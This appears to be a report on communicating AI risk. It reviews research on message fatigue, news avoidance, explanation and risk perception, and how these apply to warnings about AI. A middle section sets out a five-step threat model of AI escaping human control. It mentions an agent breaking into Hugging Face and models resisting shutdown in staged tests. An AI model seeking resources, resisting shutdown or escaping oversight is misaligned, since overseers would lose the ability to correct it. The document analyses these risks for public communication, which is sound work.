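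One explanation is that people who see a lot of vaccine messages are often interested in them. In the same study, people who intended at the first survey to look for more information were less tired of the messages by the second. Another possibility is that people who were tired of the subject dropped out. Nearly half the sample did not return, and if heavily exposed people who disliked the messages were especially likely to leave, exposure would look harmless among those who remained.

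Experiments that control how many messages people receive give stronger evidence, but their results conflict. Thomas texted women the same message about breast cancer or HPV every day for four days. Average fatigue rose from 3.07 to 3.34 on the seven-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Intention to follow the advice fell from 5.17 to 4.97. Reactance, which Thomas had expected to rise, fell over the first three days and rose only slightly on the fourth.

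Every participant received all four messages, so the study has no comparison group. The women also filled in a daily questionnaire that included all 17 fatigue statements, which might itself have tired them. Of the 636 who enrolled, only 179 completed enough surveys to be included in the analysis.

Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, did have a comparison group, which saw unrelated messages. Over nearly two weeks, they varied how often the other participants saw advertisements about distracted driving. The driving advertisements made people think more about the message and increased reactance, but not fatigue. Anger rose with each further exposure. This is almost the reverse of what Thomas found, since the women he texted grew more tired of the messages but not more resistant to them.

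Less repetition may have little effect of any kind. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance*, showed people a COVID-19 message once or twice and found no significant difference in compliance.

The audience's existing opinion may explain some of the conflict. In *Two faces of message repetition*, So and Song repeatedly showed 845 people messages about limiting climate change, using five different messages. For people who already favoured what the messages advocated, repetition made the messages easier to take in and less tiring, which increased persuasion. Repetition had the opposite effects on people who were against what the messages advocated.

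Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* concludes that communicators should repeat a message to people who agree with it, to persuade them to act, and look for a new strategy for people who disagree. This supports AI campaigners sending regular messages to existing supporters. It is less helpful for reaching people with no settled opinion about AI risk, because the published summary of the experiment describes only people with favourable or unfavourable views.

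Repetition can also change moral judgements. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, researchers texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Fifteen days later, participants rated the acts they had read about as less unethical than new ones. A campaigner who keeps posting the same story about an AI company may therefore make people more certain that it happened but less outraged by it. Posting about new, real incidents might avoid this.

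### Fear and hope for a tired audience

Campaigners might expect another frightening message to make things worse if an audience is already tired of a subject. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, studied this using messages about testing sewage for COVID-19, which shows how widely the virus is spreading in a community. They recruited 603 American adults through Prolific in July 2023, when many people were weary of the pandemic.

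Everyone read basic information about the tests. Some then read a message designed to arouse fear, others read one designed to arouse hope, and a third group read only more information. The fear and hope messages used either "we" or "you", but the choice of pronoun made no significant difference.

People who read the frightening message supported the tests slightly more than those who read the hopeful one (an average of 4.11 versus 3.91 on a five-point scale, d ≈ 0.18). They also had slightly stronger intentions to take precautions, such as wearing a mask (4.18 versus 4.02, also on a five-point scale, d ≈ 0.17). The two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to talk about the tests.

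These results are weak evidence that fear is better than hope in general. The hopeful message did not make people significantly more hopeful than the plain information did, so it was a poor test of hope. The frightening message also aroused little fear, averaging 1.73 out of 5. Jeon and Kim left the information-only group out of this comparison, so the result doesn't show that frightening people works better than just informing them.

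Fatigue was much more strongly associated with people's answers than the choice of message was. After controlling for politics and how much people cared about COVID-19, a one standard deviation increase in fatigue with COVID-19 messages was associated with about half a standard deviation less support for sewage testing (β = −0.53). The coefficients were −0.41 for willingness to talk about the tests and −0.37 for precautions. People who were tired of the pandemic in general were less keen on sewage testing, even though it was a fairly new idea.

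Frightened people felt less message fatigue (β = −0.21), although Jeon and Kim had expected them to feel more. Hopeful people also felt less (β = −0.32). The researchers suggest that emotional messages can relieve fatigue. Alternatively, people who were already sick of hearing about COVID-19 may have felt little when they read another message about it. Each person read the materials in one sitting, so the experiment can't show whether emotion would still help after the tenth message.

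### Avoiding the news

News avoidance can look like message fatigue, but fatigue is a feeling about one subject, whereas avoidance means limiting how much news one sees on any subject. Richter (2026), in *Bad News Overload?*, reports the latest figures from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report. Across 48 countries, an average of 42% of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, compared with 29% in 2017.

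Young people avoid the news about as much as other age groups do, but they see less of it. In 2025 figures from the Reuters Institute, 64% of people aged 18 to 24 saw the news every day, compared with 87% of those aged 55 and over. Young people often come across news on social media without looking for it.

Someone who avoids the news because it is full of wars may never have seen a warning about AI. Better wording will not help if they never see it, but a class or a conversation with a friend might reach them. Someone who is tired of AI warnings might follow other news closely and skip only the articles on AI. Campaigners therefore need to know which problem they have before deciding what to change.

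Gurr and Metag (2023) trace issue fatigue, or fatigue with a single issue in the news, to seeing news about that issue over a long period. Issue fatigue resembles message fatigue more than general news avoidance does, but it can arise even when nobody is trying to persuade the audience.

### When an issue drops out of the news

The media can also lose interest in an issue before most of the audience is tired of it. The economist Anthony Downs described how this happens in a 1972 essay, "Up and Down with Ecology". In what he called the issue-attention cycle, a problem passes through five stages:

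1. The problem exists and experts worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others avoid the unpleasant subject and others get bored, while a new issue takes its place.
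5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it did at the start.

Message fatigue may contribute to the fourth stage, but interest can also fall because a solution looks expensive or a war breaks out. In those cases, a less repetitive message would not restore interest.

Downs also noted that organisations and programmes set up while public interest is high often outlast it. This gives people who warn about AI a reason to ask for something lasting, such as a testing body with its own budget, while an incident is in the news. The cycle describes a common pattern but doesn't predict how long each stage will last. Interest in AI may not follow it closely, because new products and incidents keep bringing the subject back.

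### Is there a finite pool of worry?

According to another theory, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber popularized this idea, known as the finite pool of worry, in climate research. Unlike message fatigue, this drop in worry is caused by a competing danger and can happen even if people haven't heard too much about the first one.

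The COVID-19 pandemic was a good opportunity to test whether a new worry displaces existing ones, since a frightening new danger reached nearly everyone at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. The study can't show whether concern would have risen without the pandemic, so the pandemic may have held it back. But a large shift of worry from climate change to COVID-19 should have been visible.

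Attention seems to be more limited than worry. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that people posted less about climate change on Twitter as the COVID-19 pandemic got worse. A later study by Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues found that worry about COVID-19 did not displace worry about climate change, but attention to COVID-19 did reduce attention to climate change.

This may also help explain the gap between concern about AI and its salience, since people can worry about several dangers at once but can name only one as the biggest. A recession would probably make AI even less salient without making people less worried about it. Campaigners would then find it harder to get time on the news or in Parliament than to persuade people that the risk is serious.

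### Are people tired of warnings about AI?

There is little direct evidence on fatigue with AI warnings. The 35 studies in *No more messages* concern health, and none of the experiments on AI messages in earlier sections measured fatigue. Concern about AI has held steady in Pew's polls since August 2023, so years of warnings have not visibly reduced it, but people can worry about a danger and still be tired of hearing about it.

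Most people have probably not heard enough about extinction from AI to be tired of it. Most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the break-in at Hugging Face. Students on AI safety courses and people who follow the subject online hear far more about it, and may well be more tired of it.

Messages that are not warnings could also cause fatigue. People constantly see advertisements for AI products and news about AI companies, and some may ignore a warning because it looks like more of the same. Jeon and Kim's results make this plausible, since weariness with COVID-19 messages was associated with less support for a proposal that was still new. Some people may instead have stopped listening because earlier warnings seemed not to come true, which is a problem of credibility rather than fatigue.

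An experiment could measure fatigue with AI warnings directly. Researchers would reword the 17 statements, for instance as "Messages about the dangers of AI all sound the same to me", and randomly assign people to receive one of the following over four weeks:

- eight copies of the same AI warning
- eight different AI warnings
- one AI warning and seven messages on an unrelated subject
- eight messages on an unrelated subject

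Everyone would then receive the same number of messages, so the annoyance of being texted twice a week would affect all the groups equally. The researchers would measure fatigue only at the start and the end, because daily questionnaires are tiring in themselves. The effect of repeated warnings would be:

(rise in fatigue with eight AI warnings) − (rise in fatigue with eight unrelated messages)

For example, if fatigue rose by 0.5 points in the first group and 0.2 in the last, the AI warnings would account for 0.3 points. Comparing the two groups that received eight AI warnings would show whether variety helps.

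To tell resistance from inattention, the researchers could record how long people spent reading each message, as well as asking how much it annoyed them. They could also include a link to a petition in the final message and count how many people signed.

Researchers would need about 215 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the rise in Thomas's study. If half dropped out, as in Li and Shen's survey, they would have to start with about 430 per group. Checking whether repetition affects supporters and opponents differently, as So and Song found for climate change, would take roughly four times as many people for a difference of the same size. The researchers should also count how many people in each group stop opening the messages, since the most tired participants may never reach the final questionnaire.

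## Explaining how the harm would come about

Campaigners who worry about tiring their audience can explain a danger instead of repeating the warning. People have to take a bare warning, such as "AI could escape human control", on trust. A causal explanation describes the steps that would lead to the harm, so people can decide whether they believe each one.

Suppose a student hears one professor say that AI may escape human control and another say that this is nonsense. If she knows only their conclusions, she can do little but side with the professor she trusts more. Knowing the steps by which AI might escape control would let her ask the sceptic which one is wrong. Ranney and Clark (2016), in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, argue that knowing how global warming works can break such ties. Someone who accepts that greenhouse gases warm the Earth but denies that adding more of them matters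 has to explain why.

The student can also use the steps to judge news. She will see why an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment matters more than a chatbot that is rude to a customer. Somebody could intervene at every step, so she can also see where a remedy such as a proposed law would act. A person who had heard only the warning could not tell whether the law would help.

The evidence on whether explanations work is less clear than these reasons suggest. In Wilson's pilot experiment, the causal explanation raised concern less than the other three texts did, although the differences could easily have been due to chance.

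### What the audience already believes

Nobody has time to explain everything, so communicators have to choose which steps to explain. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, in *Risk Communication*, set out a method for choosing. Their principle, in the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach* (2012), is that a message should concentrate on what people need to know and do not know already. They call a person's picture of how a danger works a mental model. The method compares the experts' picture with the public's:

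1. Researchers draw an influence diagram of what experts know, with arrows from each cause to the things it affects.
2. They interview a small number of lay people, using open questions so as not to suggest answers.
3. They give a questionnaire to a larger sample to find out how common each belief is.
4. They write a message that fills the gaps and corrects the errors that matter most.
5. They test the draft on new readers and revise it.

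The second step can turn up errors that experts would never think to correct. When the team studied beliefs about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, it found that some people thought radon contaminated a house permanently, so testing seemed pointless to them. Half of any radon decays in about four days, so stopping more from getting in solves the problem. A leaflet that only stressed how dangerous radon is would have left these people frightened and unaware that they could fix the problem.

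Guessing is a poor substitute for the interviews because people overestimate how well they understand one another, and the error grows as their backgrounds differ, according to *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* in Issues in Science and Technology. Someone who has spent years reading about AI risk may well misjudge what a nurse or a plumber thinks about it.

The first step is harder for AI than for radon because physicists agree on how radon behaves, while AI researchers disagree about whether some of the arrows belong in the diagram. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) discusses how to adapt the method to emerging technologies. One workable approach for AI is to draw the disputed arrows, mark them as disputed, and tell the audience which they are.

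### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities has partly carried out the second and third steps. It asked 1,101 American adults, recruited through Prolific, whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement, and to explain their answers in their own words. About 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted these 342 explanations by theme, allowing more than one theme per explanation.

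| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | What an explanation would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Why AI deserves attention as well as climate change or war |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | A route from a capable system to the death of everyone |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Why people should prepare before the danger arrives |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% | How a system can do things that nobody told it to do |
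| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Why a useful technology can also be dangerous |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | Why a machine needs no feelings to cause damage |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | Real incidents |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | How a system can act through computers and people |

Hardly any of these people dismissed AI risk as science fiction or doubted that a program without a body could hurt anyone, though many introductions to AI risk begin by answering one of these objections. The most common reason, that other problems matter more, does not come from not knowing how AI could cause harm, so explaining how AI might escape control would not answer it. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43.3% compared with 27.8%), and many of those who gave it mentioned climate change. A teacher might do better with such students by explaining why society can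 work on two problems at once.

An explanation is more likely to persuade the people who answered "not yet". Many of them seemed to think that if AI cannot cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. They may have had further reasons, such as believing there will be time to react later. An explanation could address this by including how long it takes to write a treaty or develop a reliable test, and how quickly the systems are improving.

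The answers give an incomplete picture of why people disagree with the statement. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which invites people to argue about the ranking, and some of those who did might still support safety rules. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion. Someone who disagrees because the warning sounds like something that people unlike her would say may still write that AI is under control, and correcting her on that point won't change her mind. The answers also date from 2023, before AI agents were in common use, so fewer people may now say that AI only does what somebody has programmed it to do.

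### Experiments on explaining global warming

The best evidence on whether an explanation changes minds comes from climate research. Ranney and Clark first asked 270 visitors to San Diego parks and community college students how global warming works. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and 3% named the greenhouse effect. Nobody gave the central point, that sunlight reaches the ground mostly as visible light but leaves as infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb. Three-quarters wrongly thought damage to the ozone layer was a major cause. Yet 80% accepted that the Earth was warming. Most of them believed this without knowing how it happens, and the same is probably true of many people who worry about AI.

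The researchers then wrote a 400-word explanation, which takes about two minutes to read, and tested it on several groups. They measured acceptance of global warming on a scale from 1 to 9, and trained raters scored people's written explanations from 0 to 9.

| Participants | Measure | Before | Just after | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Berkeley students | Knowledge | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 (after 4 days) |
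| | Acceptance | 6.20 | 6.54 | 6.44 |
| 38 adults recruited online | Knowledge | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 (after 5.5 days) |
| | Acceptance | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

People learned a great deal but changed their minds only a little. In the online group, conservatives' acceptance rose about as much as other people's, so the explanation did not widen the political divide. But these experiments had no comparison group that read something else, so some of the rise in acceptance could come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. That is less likely to explain a rise that lasts several days.

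Ranney and Clark's longest test was in a high school, where 63 chemistry students had 45 minutes of teaching spread over a week. Half also estimated six key climate statistics and then learned the true figures, while the others did the same with statistics on unrelated subjects. Three days after the teaching, both groups explained the mechanism much better than before. After 34 days, the students who had seen the climate statistics kept about 70% of their gain, and the others kept about a third. Connecting the mechanism to specific figures seems to have helped students remember it. A teacher explaining AI risks could also include a few measurements, such as the length of the tasks that the best systems can complete on their own.

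Statistics also raised acceptance of warming without any explanation. When 38 people estimated seven climate figures and then saw the true ones, their acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8, at least as much as after the 400-word explanation. Cherry-picked statistics that made warming look doubtful lowered acceptance in another group, so a few facts can also easily mislead people.

Later experiments suggest that explaining the mechanism may not be what persuades people. Taube, Ranney and colleagues, in *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts*, gave the 400-word text to some German participants and a text about communication research to others. Those who read about the climate scored 4.57 for knowledge, compared with 2.17 for the others, but the two groups' acceptance of climate change was practically the same (7.00 and 6.97). With 69 and 55 people in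 these groups, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance is about a third of a point either way, so the experiment can't rule out a gain as large as the one Ranney and Clark found.

In another experiment by Taube and colleagues, some people watched a four-minute video on how warming happens and others watched one on its consequences in Germany and Bangladesh. Acceptance rose by 0.20 points after the mechanism video and 0.21 after the consequences video, and hardly changed among people who watched neither. Only the mechanism video clearly improved people's understanding, so better understanding was not necessary for acceptance to rise.

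Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020), in *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*, are more enthusiastic about explaining mechanisms than their first experiment warrants. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in global warming averaged 5.91 among people who read about the mechanism, 5.79 among those who read about the consequences and 6.00 among those who read nothing. Differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers rely instead on an indirect effect. The explanation made people feel that they understood more, and those who felt this also believed more strongly in global warming, especially if they were conservative. But the link between feeling and belief is only a correlation, and people already inclined to believe may have been readier to say that the text had taught them something.

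An explanation therefore reliably teaches people how something works, and sometimes makes them slightly more convinced that it is happening. People communicating about AI risk should probably expect to convince fewer readers this way, because several steps in the case for AI catastrophe are conjecture, whereas the greenhouse effect is settled physics. A sceptic who looks for a faulty step in the greenhouse effect will not find one, but a reader who examines the case for AI catastrophe as closely may end up less convinced, which is fair if the step they doubt is weak.

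### Feeling that one understands

People who have heard an explanation may think they understand it better than they do. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this error the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, of facts such as capital cities, or of procedures such as cooking pasta.

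Part of the trouble may be that people confuse using a thing with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who writes to a chatbot every day may feel that they understand it, and so feel qualified to dismiss a warning about it, without knowing how it was trained.

Good explanations can create the same illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, as in an online video. A viewer may finish a smooth video on AI risk feeling convinced and informed, but be unable to answer a friend's first objection.

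Philip Fernbach and colleagues hoped that showing people they understood a policy less well than they thought would also make their views less extreme. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), they report that people who had to explain in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and took more moderate positions, whereas people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. The idea appeals to people who teach contentious subjects, and it became popular.

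The study's finding has not held up well. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists two and counts both as failures. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three replications with more than 1,000 participants in total. After trying to explain the policies, participants felt they understood them less, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. FORRT's entry on these replications notes that in 2023 Walker and colleagues reported more extreme positions when people spelled out their understanding.

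The part that survived is still useful in a classroom. If a teacher asks students to write down, step by step, how AI might escape human control, the students will probably notice what they cannot explain, and the teacher then knows what to cover next. It would be a mistake to use the exercise to try to soften the views of a student who thinks the whole subject is hype, or one who thinks everyone is doomed.

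### A poll of ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested how ordinary people react to explanations of AI risk. They used the arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. Each argument consists of a few short premises. The "second species" argument, for example, starts from the premise that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, and concludes that AI with superior abilities would dominate humans.

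Grace and Young polled about 570 people over four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

In the largest round, 65% of people did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The most effective arguments were about people misusing the power AI gives them, AI speeding up the development of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI as a rival with its own goals were less effective.

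One of the eleven texts was a decoy, presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but saying only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was among the least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk, yet people rated it the third most compelling. They may have reasonably found it compelling that AI will change music. A high rating therefore did not show that an argument had made anyone more worried. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

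The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. The text said that typical experts put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 0.4% to 5%. Half of the participants had initially estimated 11% or higher, so they learned that experts were less worried than they were. A figure of 5% can alarm someone who thought the risk was zero and reassure someone who guessed 20%. Speakers who want to quote a survey of researchers should first find out roughly how high their audience already thinks the risk is.

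In the first round, the arguments came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Grace and Young attribute this to the counterarguments, because estimates rose overall in later rounds without them. Teachers should still include objections, even though a campaigner might conclude that it is better to leave them out. Students will meet the objections sooner or later, and someone who lowers an estimate after hearing both sides may have understood the subject better.

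The poll is weak evidence on all these points, and Grace and Young present it as a casual exercise without careful checks. With eleven texts and 500 people, about 45 people read each one. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is plausible when most people stay put and a few jump a long way. The margin of error for one argument would then be about:

2 × 15 ÷ √45 ≈ 4.5 percentage points

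That is more than three times the average rise, so the ranking of the arguments could be largely due to chance. The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider raised and lowered their estimates more often, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who saw buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" gave lower initial estimates.

### Turning a warning into steps

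A writer can expand the claim "AI could escape human control" into a chain of five steps. The version below adapts the argument about competent AI systems with the wrong goals from a list by AI Impacts, and takes some of the objections from the same list.

| Step | What people have observed | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies build AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision. | Observed. Companies already sell such agents. | Few people dispute this. |
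| 2. Training does not reliably keep these systems within the limits that their developers intend. | Observed in particular cases, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. | Developers may fix this before the systems become much more powerful. |
| 3. A capable system tries to get resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. | Disputed. Some models have resisted shutdown in staged tests, which may say little about ordinary use. | A system might have modest goals that it can reach without extra power. |
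| 4. AI systems become able to defeat the people who try to stop them. | Conjecture. | There are many forms of power, and greater competence may not beat all of them. |
| 5. The systems then use their control in ways that kill people or permanently exclude them from decisions. | Conjecture. | Powerful countries often dominate weaker ones without wiping them out. |

A speaker could put this in plain words:

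"Companies are building AI that works towards goals by itself. They can't yet keep it within the limits they set, and last summer some of it broke into another company's computers. Many researchers expect more capable systems to hold on to power, because power helps with almost any task. Nobody has seen an AI that people could not eventually stop. If someone ever builds one, we don't know whether it would leave us any say in what happens next."

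This takes less than half a minute to say. The wording changes with the strength of the evidence, from "they can't yet" to "many researchers expect" and "we don't know". Listeners who hear every step stated as certain will feel cheated when they learn that the later ones are conjecture.

The chain also shows which step each remedy addresses. Independent tests before release deal with the second step. Limits on an agent's access to money and computers deal with the third. A cap on the size of training runs and a ban are both meant to prevent the fourth. Someone who doubts the fourth step may still support testing, since the first two steps are enough to justify it.

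People can also update the chain themselves. If a company learned to train agents that never crossed their limits, the second step would become less plausible. If an agent copied itself to outside computers and kept running for months, the fourth step would seem less speculative.

### Why more detail can mislead

Every step that an outcome requires makes it less likely. The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone gives the five steps probabilities of 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 50%. The chance that the chain has got as far as each step is:

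- Step 1: 95%
- Step 2: 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%
- Step 3: 0.76 × 0.6 ≈ 46%
- Step 4: 0.46 × 0.4 ≈ 18%
- Step 5: 0.18 × 0.5 ≈ 9%

A writer then makes the story more vivid by adding that the system belongs to an American company (60% likely) and takes over before 2029 (20% likely). The chance that the whole story happens is 0.09 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 1%.

The longer story will feel more likely to many readers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a subsequent suspension of US-Soviet relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, even though a suspension occurs in every case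 where both events happen. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

Explaining an outcome can make it seem more likely even when people write the explanation themselves. Rotman and colleagues cite research in which people who had to explain why a particular football team would win came to think it was more likely to win. They also cite the psychologist Derek Koehler's suggestion that once people have an explanation, they find it harder to consider alternatives.

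It can be reasonable to become more worried after hearing a detailed story. Someone who could not imagine any way for AI to cause a catastrophe learns something when she hears a plausible one, and she might reasonably raise her estimate of a catastrophe from 3% to 6%. But it would be a mistake to give the story itself a 10% chance while giving a catastrophe of any kind only 6%.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. They may multiply the steps of one scenario, get a tiny number and announce that AI is safe. But the 9% above covers only one route. If people using AI to build a catastrophic weapon were a separate route with a 5% chance, and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

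1 − (0.91 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

In practice the routes are not independent. AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often describe the same scenario in different terms, so nobody should combine their probabilities as if they were independent.

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. It narrates, almost month by month, how a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. In one of its two endings, the companies race on and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and people keep control of the technology, but only a small group holds that control.

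A forecaster who has to say what happens in each month will notice gaps that a general argument would hide, and readers can check specific predictions against events. But events are extremely unlikely to follow the whole story, as the authors would surely agree. They said at the time that their own median estimates for the arrival of human-level AI were somewhat later than the dates in the story.

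Readers can easily lose sight of this, especially because the title includes a year. Some who are convinced may plan their lives around 2027, while some who are not may treat the first missed date as proof that the danger was imaginary. But the argument that AI could speed up AI research does not depend on the month in which it happens. Anyone who recommends the scenario should therefore say which parts the argument depends on and which are there to make it concrete.

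A teacher could also ask students to write a rival scenario before discussing the original. One group might describe a different way that humans lose control of AI, and another might describe governments acting in time on the first warning signs. If Koehler is right that explaining one outcome makes people less likely to consider others, writing a rival scenario should help students see *AI 2027* as one possible future among many.

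## Warning about harm that nobody can yet see

A scenario such as *AI 2027* has to help readers picture an unfamiliar harm, while most warnings are about harms people already know. Many smokers know someone who died of lung cancer, and people who live by a river have often seen it flood. Nobody has seen an AI take control from people, so even readers who accept every step of the argument have to imagine how it ends.

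### Examples, closeness and feedback

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called availability. The shortcut often works because common things are usually easy to remember, but news coverage can distort people's judgment. In a study from the 1970s, Americans thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma did, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

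Most people's only examples of an AI catastrophe come from films. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brings up "Terminator" and says people relate to it. A film helps people picture the danger, but it also gives them a reason to dismiss it as fiction.

Real examples can mislead too. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied American flood plains in the early 1960s, found that people tended to treat the worst flood they had lived through as the worst they needed to prepare for. Their effect also fades. Justin Gallagher found that Americans buy more flood insurance in the year after a flood, but that the increase gradually disappears.

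A danger can also seem psychologically distant, meaning far away in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. According to the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about distant events in general terms and about close ones in concrete detail. Extinction would happen to everyone, everywhere, so it feels distant mainly because it seems unlikely and nobody can say when it might come. Readers can work out that they would die too, so telling them adds little. They are more likely to lack a believable account of how life as they know it could lead to the disaster.

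*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* reports less evidence that fear appeals work for distant threats than for immediate ones. For example, warning teenagers that smoking causes bad breath has changed their behaviour more than warning them about their health in later life. In the paper's own trial, students read an interactive story in which heavy drinking caused harm either soon or years later. The timing made no clear difference to how able they felt to drink less, but with only 123 students the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

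People who take precautions against an unseen danger also get no feedback on whether the precautions worked. A driver who brakes feels the car slow down, but someone who gets a flu vaccine and stays well can't tell whether the vaccine helped. Researchers can estimate the vaccine's effect by comparing thousands of people who had it with thousands who did not. A treaty on advanced AI would cover the whole world, so they would have no comparison group.

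### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how new they were and how well people could control them. In a 1987 article, Slovic reported that two broad factors accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. People dread a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. They regard it as unknown when it is new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to do harm. Nuclear power scored high on both factors. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

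*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. Based on Slovic's work, we would therefore expect people to see it as risky, and in polls they say they do. People can believe in a danger they can't see, but they have few occasions to think about it, which may partly explain why so few name AI as the country's biggest problem.

Slovic also noticed that people read some accidents as signs of worse to come. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little alarm beyond their families, because people understand how trains crash, while a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause widespread alarm. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to much stricter regulation and helped turn the public against nuclear power. If people see AI the same way, a minor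 incident could raise more concern than years of argument.

### Do people avoid thoughts of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail to mobilise people, and call all three well established. One, based on terror management theory, is that people avoid reminders of death. The theory also predicts that such reminders make people cling to their view of the world. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would then attract attention but lead most readers to dismiss the message.

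The theory once seemed well supported. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments found a fairly large average effect. In a typical experiment, some people wrote about their own death and others wrote about something else, such as watching television. Those who had written about death then showed a stronger preference for an essay praising their country over one criticising it.

Later attempts to repeat these results have mostly failed. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated one of the classic experiments in 17 laboratories with 1,550 people. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others worked from the published description, but neither approach reproduced the effect. Defenders of the theory replied that several laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and that the effect appeared in the laboratories that had taken advice once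 the under-recruited ones were excluded. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data in many ways, and most of their analyses favoured no effect. Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also found no effect in two experiments of their own.

People may still avoid the subject of death for simpler reasons, such as finding it unpleasant. But messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, and they did better than messages about extinction in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. This result and the health research described earlier make avoidance of death the weakest of the three explanations.

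### Do people misjudge fast growth?

Another reason is that people underestimate growth that keeps doubling. Suppose the longest task an AI can complete by itself would take a person one hour in January, two hours in May and four in September. If the doubling continues every four months, the figure a year later will be:

4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 hours

Someone who expects the latest increase of two hours to repeat itself will predict only 10 hours.

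People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which can affect their support for precautions. In March 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans imagined COVID-19 spreading by a steady amount each day, when cases were in fact multiplying. Participants warned about this mistake gave more accurate estimates and were more willing to support social distancing. Describing growth by how quickly cases double can also help. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people underestimated a disease's spread less when they read this than when they read the percentage growth rate.

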